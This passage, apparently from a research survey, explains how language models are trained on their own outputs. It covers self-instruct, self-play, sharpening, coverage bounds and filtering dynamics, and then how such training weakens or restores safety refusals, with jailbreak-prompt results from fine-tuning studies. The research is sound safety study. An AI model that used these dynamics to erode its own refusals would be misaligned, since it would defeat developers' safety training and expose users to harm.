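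The ratings did not have to be very accurate. Li and colleagues tested the rating models on 250 pairs that a person had labelled, and many of the pairs the models selected were not good. Training on the selected pairs still helped, because they included a larger share of good pairs than the full collection did. This is an example of the filter formula given earlier.

### Building safety behaviour from a model's own answers

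Self-generated data can also create a safeguard. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started with the base LLaMA-65b model and fewer than 300 lines of human-written text: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. The model generated requests using a version of Self-Instruct. Twenty of the seed prompts steered it towards questions that a model with fixed knowledge cannot answer reliably, such as those about future events.

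The model then answered each request using the principles and worked examples in its prompt. One principle is that the assistant should discourage illegal or harmful activity, and another covers out-of-date knowledge. In one example, a user asks who the president of the United States is in 2025. The assistant first writes a private note that its knowledge ends in 2021 and names the rules that apply. It then tells the user that it cannot know, and gives the president at the time its knowledge ended. The model likewise wrote a note and an answer for each new request, and its answer to a harmful one could be a refusal with reasons.

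Sun and colleagues deleted the principles, worked examples and notes, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining pairs of requests and final answers. This trained the model to give the careful answer without the prompt, which moved the prompt's effect into the weights. On a test where the model chooses the better of two answers, its harmlessness score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, compared with 0.95 for ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model also did better on alignment tests than the base model did with the principles in its prompt. However, choosing between two answers is easier than writing a refusal, so these scores do not directly measure how often the model would refuse.

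The base model could already produce careful answers when the prompt called for them. The principles determined which behaviour to train, and training made careful answers the default.

A similar method improves answers through revision. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *SELF*, had a model draft an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$, write a critique $f$ of the draft, and then write a revised answer $\hat r$. The probability that this process ends in a particular revised answer is

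$$\Psi(\hat r \mid p) = \sum_{r,\,f} P(r \mid p)\, P(f \mid p, r)\, P(\hat r \mid p, r, f),$$

where the sum covers every possible draft and critique. The model also judges the revised answers and discards poor ones. Training on the rest moves its direct answers towards $\Psi$, so the next version can give in one step what the previous version needed three steps to reach. That version then writes the data for another round.

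On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 6.82% compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model first learned to criticize and revise its work from examples written by an annotator. Lu and colleagues mixed these examples back in during later rounds so that it would not forget the skill.

### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a model writes both the problems it practises on and the solutions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one model in two roles, a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them.

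Most tasks start with the model writing a short program and an input. Python, the programming language, runs the program and supplies the output, so the answer key does not depend on the model being right. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. With the input 3, it returns 7. Zhao and colleagues use such material for three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
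- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on pairs held back from the solver.

Python also rejects proposed programs that crash, give different outputs when run twice, or use packages that could harm the computer they run on.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

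$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives no reward for trivial or impossible tasks. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts per task, the proposer receives 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times. As the solver improves, the reward for familiar tasks falls and the proposer has to find harder ones.

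Training started from a single supplied example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming benchmarks, and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained model's combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people selected.

In further experiments with the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, the overall score fell by 1.4 points when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks and asking it to write something different. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to judge difficulty. The starting model also mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. That model also produced some reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning.

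### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Python can check a program's output but not whether a conversation was helpful. For tasks like conversation, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a reward model, the model that predicts human preferences in RLHF. The method improved language models without any training examples, especially in conversation, but the quality of the reward model's scores limits how far the models can improve.

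Other researchers have looked for more tasks with checkable answers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks by using rewards that can be broken into checkable parts. It also cites 2026 work that extends self-play to formal verification, long documents and search agents.

Training examples for agents, which use tools and act over many steps, must show which tools to use and how to respond to the results, as well as a question and an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one approach that divides the work between three roles. In their example, a proposer invents a user who wants to know the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella, along with a forecasting tool and the correct answer. An actor calls the tool, receives a simulated forecast of rain on Saturday and sun on Sunday, and advises taking an umbrella on Saturday. A verifier then checks that the call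 was valid and matched the request, and that the advice fits the forecast. Only examples that pass every check go into the training data.

Filters for ordinary text have also become more thorough. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a typical sequence that removes examples with similar meanings, text that a reference model rates as incoherent, badly formatted entries, and answers that a judge model scores poorly. The first step catches paraphrases that ROUGE-L misses. Some developers control difficulty, for example by making research questions harder until a leading agent fails.

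Developers train models on model-written data partly because human text is in short supply. One projection that van Duijn and colleagues cite gives 2028 as the median date for using up the public supply. They describe current practice as a loop in which a generator expands a small set of seeds, a filter selects from the results, and the trained model can become the generator for the next round. The generator may be the model in training, a stronger model, or several models with different roles, so a lot of what developers call synthetic data is not strictly self-training.

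### What comes from outside

Each of these methods needs an input to start generation, a way to select from the results, and a standard for what counts as good. People either supply all three or build the systems that do.

| Method | Seeds | Filter | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | Human-written tasks | Word overlap and format rules | Following instructions |
| Backtranslation (Li and colleagues) | Human examples and web passages | The model's ratings | Answering like a good assistant |
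| Self-alignment (Sun and colleagues) | Prompts and worked examples | Removal of poor or repeated requests | Sixteen written principles |
| Self-revision (Lu and colleagues) | Outside prompts and an annotator's critiques | The model's critiques | Answers like the annotator's revisions |
| Self-play (Zhao and colleagues) | One trivial program | Python | Solving problems that are hard but possible |

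The seed set can be very small if the filter is strong. Absolute Zero needed almost no examples because people had already built a checker and decided which kinds of problem the checker would accept. Even the models that rate their own work, in the second and fourth rows, were first trained on human examples.

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, tested how much of this outside help a model can do without. They had small base models write text with no prompt except the marker that begins a document, then trained them on about five million tokens of it. They removed passages that overlapped with the benchmark tests but did not select for quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not reproduce these gains. But some of the gains were temporary. With the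 most varied text, the model's GSM8K score rose sharply and then fell back towards its starting level.

Llama-3.2-1B improved only on comprehension tests, with no gain in mathematics and worse results in coding. The small Qwen model gained most from its own writing, less from Qwen2.5-7B's, and least from Qwen3-8B's, even though Qwen3-8B was the most capable of the three.

So a model can gain something from its own text without seeds or a quality filter. It is harder to do without a goal, because if improvements can fade as training continues, someone has to decide what to measure and when to stop.

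Training on unselected text can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In a related experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained the base model Pythia-6.9B on its own writing and tested how many passages from its pretraining text it could repeat word for word. At the higher of two learning rates, the number fell from about 540 to 34, while the model's benchmark scores held steady or improved.

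## What can self-training add, and what decides its direction?

GPT-3 followed instructions far better after training on its own flawed examples, and a small Qwen model improved at mathematics after training on its own unfiltered output. These gains are puzzling because everything a model writes comes from its weights, so training on that text should not teach it anything the weights did not already hold. Either this argument is wrong, or the gains consist of something other than new knowledge.

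### What the objection rules out

The formal version of the objection is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Text computed from a model's weights cannot contain more information about the correct answers to some mathematics problems than the weights do. Sampling at random doesn't help, because randomness carries no information about the answers unless something links the two, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out.

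The theorem ignores how hard the information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. Decrypting it adds no information in the theorem's sense, because unlimited computation could recover the message anyway, but a reader can do far more with the decrypted version. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. By the usual measures of information it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm are short and simple, yet it reached superhuman strength.

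The theorem also applies only to a closed loop, where nothing from outside affects the data. If someone runs the code a model writes and keeps the programs that work, the test results add information that the weights may have lacked. Even sceptics about self-improvement accept this. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the direction of improvement must come from a criterion that does more than reflect the model.

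### Sharpening

Some self-training improves a model without any outside check. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that it adds no information and explain the gain as a saving in computation. They start from the premise that models often judge answers better than they write them.

For example, suppose a model begins its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and ends with a 6% answer instead of the 36% one. Finding the most likely complete answer can be extremely hard when answers are long, but it is easy to compute the probability of a particular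 answer by multiplying each token's probability given the tokens before it.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model's probability towards answers with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. The score could be the model's own rating of the answer, or the number of its other answers that agree. For their proofs they use the logarithm of the answer's probability,

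$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before self-training. To sharpen it by fine-tuning, they take $n$ prompts, sample $N$ answers to each, and keep the best one:

$$y_i^{\text{BoN}} = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le N} r_{\text{self}}(y_{i,j} \mid x_i).$$

"BoN" stands for best-of-$N$. They then train on the winners:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i^{\text{BoN}} \mid x_i),$$

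where $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce. This last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its effect is that the new model tends to give on its first attempt an answer that the old model needed $N$ attempts to find.

Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on several small models with problems in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the likeliest of 50 answers beat taking one at random for every model and task, but it beat greedy decoding only for some. They then fine-tuned on the selected answers in four promising cases. Compared with greedy decoding by the original model, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH (competition problems), 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on the easier GSM8K problems. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. These are relative gains, and they are on the generous side because they come from the best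 point in each training run.

The self-reward depends on an answer's probability, which falls with every extra token, so it favours short answers. When GPT-3.5 answered GSM8K problems, for example, selection favoured answers that left out useful reasoning, and accuracy fell.

Sharpening also has no means of telling a correct favourite from a wrong one. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. Its ideal result is

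$$\pi_\beta^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model has only two possible answers, training raises a 60% probability of the right answer to 69%, but lowers a 40% probability to 31%. Sharpening helps on mathematics because these models tended to give correct answers higher probabilities. That is a property of the models and might not hold elsewhere.

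It does fail in long runs of a related method, which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, until in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. In an experiment the paper cites, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but went wrong with 512 or more. The paper's explanation is that training on any problem strengthens habits shared by all answers, such as a format or a favourite number, while what the model learns about one problem is strengthened only by training on that problem.

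*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a rival account of why learning without feedback works. It treats several such methods as a search for answers that predict one another well. On this account, a model improves because true answers tend to fit together, though a set of false answers can too.

### How rare can a useful answer be?

Training can only strengthen an answer that turns up. Suppose a model gives a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem 2% of the time. The chance of seeing it at least once in 50 independent samples is

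$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 samples. If the model gives the answer once in ten thousand attempts, 50 samples will include it about 0.5% of the time, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 samples. The filter also has to choose the answer from among the samples.

Huang and colleagues summarize this difficulty in a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

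where $y^\star(x)$ is the answer with the highest probability, the one that sharpening aims for. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over prompts. If the model gives that answer 2% on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. A large coefficient means poor coverage, and a few difficult prompts can dominate it. With 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, it is 501.

They then prove a lower bound. Consider any method that learns about the original model only by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities. In the worst case, the total number of samples $m$ has to satisfy

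$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \, \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2 \,(1 + \log(C/\epsilon))}.$$

Here $C$ is the limit on the coverage coefficient, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the method may fail, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". If the target answer becomes ten times rarer, the bound grows almost tenfold. Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning comes close to this minimum, so no other filter of the same kind could do much better in the worst case.

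Exploration can relax the coverage requirement. Best-of-$N$ keeps sampling from the original model, even if that model rarely produces the desired answers. An exploring method updates the model as it goes and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. This helps when answers share features. If an answer's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the method can learn the $d$ weights from the answers it has tried and use them to predict the scores of others. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then depends on $d$ instead of coverage, which in some cases reduces it exponentially.

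Large language models may not have such a convenient structure, and the saving may not extend to running time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that, in a similar setting with an external reward, a method without coverage can still need few judgements from whoever supplies the reward, but poor coverage sets a minimum on the computation required. The exploration theorem also assumes a limit on how improbable any answer can be, so it does not cover answers whose starting probability is exactly zero.

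In theory, a language model gives nearly every token some probability. In practice, developers often sample only from the most likely tokens, which sets the probability of the rest to zero. If an answer is rare enough, a limited number of samples is also unlikely to include it, so the model effectively has no coverage of that answer.

Coverage comes mainly from pretraining. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ selection to succeed, and that next-token prediction tends to provide it for the kinds of answer in the training text. When that text lacks the right kind of answer, they think pretraining is unlikely to cover it. This may partly explain why filtering biohazard text out of pretraining data makes a model harder to retrain for harm.

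### Does training ever go beyond coverage?

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times and a checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The update depends on how each attempt compares with the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is now a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time would produce such a group 85% of the time with eight attempts.

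Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each and measured the share of mathematics problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by 0.5 percentage points on average. The researchers then ran three rounds of a different procedure. Each round began with a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the trained model's limit. This small amount of outside material supplied coverage that the models' own attempts lacked, and the share rose by 9.8 points over the original models.

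Other measurements also suggest that this training mostly makes existing successes more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model failed under greedy decoding but solved after training. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that, with the same number of attempts, the questions models could no longer solve after training outnumbered those they could newly solve.

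Whether self-training can add new abilities is still unsettled. The study of the 29 problems also found that much longer training raised accuracy from 30% to 41% after an apparent plateau, and it attributes some real gains in reasoning to sustained training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that results depend on the starting model, the task and the length of training, and cites a project that kept solving new kinds of difficult problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expanded capability as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Nobody can make unlimited attempts, so a solution that appears after training may be new, or it may be one that the original model could already produce, but very rarely.

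The distinction matters less for safety than for mathematics. If a harmful answer goes from one in a million responses to one in ten, the change is serious even if the answer itself isn't new.

### When a model judges better than it writes

Once good answers turn up, the model still has to recognize them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability separately from the training that follows. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers and $g$ the model that scores them. A weighting rule $w$ turns the score $\hat u_g$ into a weight, which can be as simple as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The filtered answers then have the distribution

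$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is the average quality of the answers, here their accuracy. If half of a model's answers are right, and 57% of those it keeps are right, the gap is seven points. In self-improvement $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

A positive gap requires answers that vary in quality and a judge whose scores correlate with that quality. The retrained model benefits from the gap only if it also reproduces the filtered answers faithfully.

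Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several families. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 was right 53% of the time, and filtering its own answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 7.4 points, depending on how it judged them. The half-billion-parameter version was right 11% of the time, and filtering often made its data worse, with changes ranging from −3.7 to 0.4 points. With some judging methods, larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Size was not the only factor, since the smallest Qwen-2 model gained up to 4.6 points.

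The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, presumably because checking a fact requires knowing it. A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could check grids well enough to benefit from filtering. Qwen-2-72B solved 9% of small puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 points.

Safety looks like a favourable case for self-judgement. The earlier experiments with hidden states showed that models often represent a conversation as harmful internally even when they go on to answer. If a model's scores can reflect that representation, it can pick out the safer of its own replies, but whether it does depends on what it is asked to score.

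Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle on Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero in two or three rounds at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts. This loss disappeared when the researchers used the true answers instead of the model's judgements. The model had probably been converging on wrong answers that it judged correct.

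### Why the gains run out

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a pair of equations. The solver is the model answering once. The verifier is the same model choosing the best of several answers. Let $U_s$ and $U_v$ be the average uncertainty of the answers each produces, measured as their negative log-probability, so lower is better. The equations are

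$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E,$$

where $t$ counts training epochs and $E$ grows with the gap $G = U_s - U_v$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast each role improves. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in sharpening.) Training pulls the solver towards answers that the verifier chose, so the solver improves faster, $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ and the gap narrows. If $E$ is roughly a straight line, $kG - b$, the solution is

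$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\, e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},$$

with $G_0$ the initial gap and $G_\infty = b/k$ the gap that remains. Progress is quick at first and fades as the gap approaches its limit. In one small model, the rate $k(\alpha-\beta)$ was 0.244 per epoch, which means that the part of the gap still to close halved about every three epochs.

The curves fitted well, explaining over 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty across ten epochs. The model's accuracy rose over the same epochs from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, but those figures are for the training questions. Many processes that level off resemble an exponential curve, and Sun, Liang and colleagues chose the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. The equations also track certainty, which can keep growing while accuracy falls,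 as the majority-vote experiments show.

Data from a better outside source can raise the limit. On MATH, replacing some of the chosen answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where self-training had already brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, the replacements made little difference or slightly hurt results. It hardly mattered whether the outside answers were added early or late.

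### What a filter does round after round

A filter can select for almost anything. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods that run the same loop of generating and filtering. STaR keeps reasoning that ends in a correct answer, while Constitutional AI keeps replies that follow written safety principles.

The effect of repeated filtering is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of one kind of reply to the other. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to some set of requests are safe, and a filter keeps 90% of the safe replies and 30% of the unsafe ones. The odds of a safe reply start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Filtering multiplies them by $0.9/0.3 = 3$. If the retrained model copies the filtered data exactly, each further round multiplies them by three again, so after $n$ rounds

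$$\text{odds}_n = 1.5 \times 3^n.$$

Over three rounds, the odds become 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, or safe shares of 82%, 93% and 98%. Unsafe replies are nearly eliminated even though the filter lets through almost a third of what it should stop. The same arithmetic applies whatever the filter favours, and a behaviour with no coverage stays at zero.

Exact copying is a strong assumption, because real students can score below or above the filtered data. Some of Song and colleagues' models scored higher than their filtered data because fine-tuning had also taught them the required answer format.

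The calculation also assumes that the filter makes its mistakes at random. If it instead always accepts the same 30% of unsafe replies and the same 90% of safe ones, and always rejects the rest, the first round still raises the safe share to 82%. But the filter accepts every remaining reply in the second round, so the share stays at 82%. A model judging its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes in this way, which would help explain why the measured gaps vanished so quickly.

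Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of the odds calculation. In their setting, people see several outputs and tend to pick those with a higher reward $r(x)$. When they choose from a very large number of outputs, one round of retraining gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]},$$

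where $p_t(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ after $t$ rounds. The odds between two outputs therefore change by a factor of $e$ raised to the difference in their rewards, and a factor of three corresponds to a difference of about 1.1. Repeated long enough, the process leaves only the best-rated outputs that the first model could already produce.

They demonstrated this with a model that generates small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 and retrained. When the filter favoured pictures that a classifier took for planes, the model produced only planes within ten rounds. In another run the filter favoured pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The mix of classes became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A filter for helpfulness or finished tasks could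 affect refusals in the same indirect way if they tend to score lower. Mixing in real pictures at every round kept the classes roughly balanced, although the average reward still rose.

The filter can change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift in response to what they see, and whose choices then become training data. It also cites work in which several models learn from one another's outputs, which can weaken or even reverse the effect of well-meant selection.

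### Back to the circularity puzzle

If a model occasionally answers harmful requests, self-training could make it do so reliably by repeatedly selecting those answers as training data. If the model only ever refuses, self-training cannot remove its refusals, because there are no other responses to select.

Self-training guided only by the model's own preferences would probably make refusals more common, because sharpening reinforces the model's preferred reply, and its preferred reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. A self-reward based on probability also favours short, predictable text. Refusals fit this description because they use stock phrasing, while the probability of other answers is spread over many wordings. And since refusals to different harmful requests open in similar ways, training on each one should reinforce the others. These are predictions from theory, and they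 depend on what else is in the training data.

The direct route therefore weakens refusals only if something in the selection works against the model's own tendency, by design or by accident. The model supplies the candidates, and the selection rule largely determines which become its normal behaviour. Neither coverage nor the odds calculation limits forgetting, the other route.

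## When does training on a model's own answers protect its refusals?

How much other training weakens a model's refusals depends partly on who wrote the training text. A model already assigns high probability to its own wording, so training on it changes the model less than training on someone else's. Since 2024, researchers have tested in several experiments whether this difference protects safety training. It mostly does, but the protection is partial, and some kinds of self-training remove it.

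### Rewriting the training answers

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model on examples of a particular job, such as solving school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the job, but it also pulls the model towards the style of whoever wrote the answers. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suspected that the mismatch between that style and the model's own causes much of the forgetting of earlier training.

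Their remedy, self-distillation fine-tuning, adds one step. The model sees each request $x$ together with its reference answer $y$ and writes its own version,

$$\tilde y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, y).$$

Fine-tuning then raises $P(\tilde y \mid x)$, the probability of the model's reworded answer, instead of $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the original. The reworded answer still takes its content from the original. For mathematics problems, the researchers used the model's version only if it reached the same final answer, and otherwise kept the original.

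The test used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which gave safe replies to 99.8% of harmful requests, and to 88.9% when the requests carried extra text designed to defeat refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers, cut these figures to 81.7% and 26.5%. With rewritten answers, they were 96.4% and 72.7%. Fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems cut them to 82.1% and 54.8%, and rewriting raised them only to 87.1% and 65.6%. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 29.4% to 34.4% with rewritten answers, compared with 31.9% with the originals.

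On plain harmful requests, rewriting prevented about four fifths of the loss of safe replies from training on Dolly but less than a third of the loss from GSM8K. This is possibly because more of the original answers stayed in the GSM8K data, since Yang and colleagues found that forgetting shrank as the share of rewritten answers grew. The size of the benefit is also a little uncertain because they detected safe replies by matching keywords, which favors a model that keeps its old stock phrases over one that has learned to decline in other words.

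### Fresh answers and stale ones

Yang and colleagues' model wrote all its answers before training began. *Retaining by Doing* describes experiments that distinguish training on those older answers from training on answers the model writes as it learns. In these experiments, researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests.

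Training on a larger model's answers caused severe forgetting, as did training on correct answers that the model itself had written beforehand. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing. Reinforcement learning, which uses new answers at every step, caused even less forgetting. Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points in general knowledge from the larger model's answers but lost an average of 38.5 points in other areas. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. These averages combine safety with mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how refusals fared alone.

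The researchers also tested two of the other differences between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model had little effect in most cases. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less but forgot a similarly small amount. That left the freshness of the data as the main cause of the low forgetting.

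Their explanation uses the fact that KL divergence has a direction. Let $\pi^\ast$ be an ideal model that has the new skill and has kept the old ones, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the first of these quantities, and reinforcement learning reduces the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\ast \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^\ast).$$

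The first is an average over the ideal model's answers. It is large when the trained model gives any of them a low probability, so training has to make all of them likely enough, which may make old behaviour less likely. The second is an average over the trained model's own answers, so training adjusts only what the model currently writes.

In a simple simulation, the researchers represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate bell curves. By the time the simulated model had learned 90% of the new curve, fine-tuning had reduced its overlap with the old one by 12%, while the on-policy method had left the old curve largely intact. But when the model had only one curve, which had to move from the old position to the new one, it forgot slightly more with the on-policy method than with fine-tuning. The protection therefore depends on old and new behaviour being separable inside the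 model. Refusing to help with a weapon seems separable from solving an arithmetic puzzle, but less so from a new task that is itself about how to answer sensitive requests.

### Restoring refusals without a teacher

A model's own data can also bring back refusals that other training has weakened. Training a model to reason at length often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. Developers can repair this by training the model on refusals written by a larger one, but doing so may reduce its reasoning ability somewhat. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model with weakened refusals write the repair data itself.

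The researchers gave the model harmful requests, each with an instruction saying that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model wrote out its reasoning and a refusal. It answered harmless requests without this instruction. A separate safety classifier discarded unsafe replies, and the researchers trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed. This moves the effect of a prompt into the weights, as in the earlier self-alignment experiment with sixteen principles. The method assumes that the model can still recognize harm and refuse when told to.

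The table compares the results with two sets of training data from larger models. SafeChain uses answers from DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, and STAR-1 uses about a thousand carefully selected examples. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is an error rate, which averages the harmful-reply rates on three sets of requests and the refusal rate on a set of harmless ones. The second is the average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

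| Model | Before | Own data | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 29.7 / 44.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 5.1 / 77.2 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 4.5 / 78.4 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 19.1 / 67.6 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 |

Self-written data gave the lowest error rate in six of the seven models that Lee, Park and colleagues tested. The exception was R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 made the model safer but lowered its reasoning score by about three points. SafeChain made some models less safe, raising Qwen3-8B's harmful-reply rate from 4.5% to 39.0% on one of the three sets. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students also became less safe after learning from another model's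 safety answers. It attributes this partly to forgetting and partly to small flaws in the teacher that grew larger in the students.

The table makes the effect of authorship look better established than it is, because the methods differ in more than who wrote the answers. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the self-written data and later judged which replies were harmful, which could make the method look better than it is. A swap between two models of similar size is more informative. Lee, Park and colleagues used the same instruction to get safety data from Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's data. The R1 model's error rate fell by 14.3 points, so training on another model's refusals can work. But both models reasoned worse afterwards, and Qwen lost 22.6 points, so another model's data can do damage even when the two models are similar in size.

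A short piece of theory makes sense of this. For one request, let $\alpha$ be the share of the model's answers that pass the safety filter, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of those passing answers. If $p$ is the original model and $r$ is any other distribution of passing answers, then

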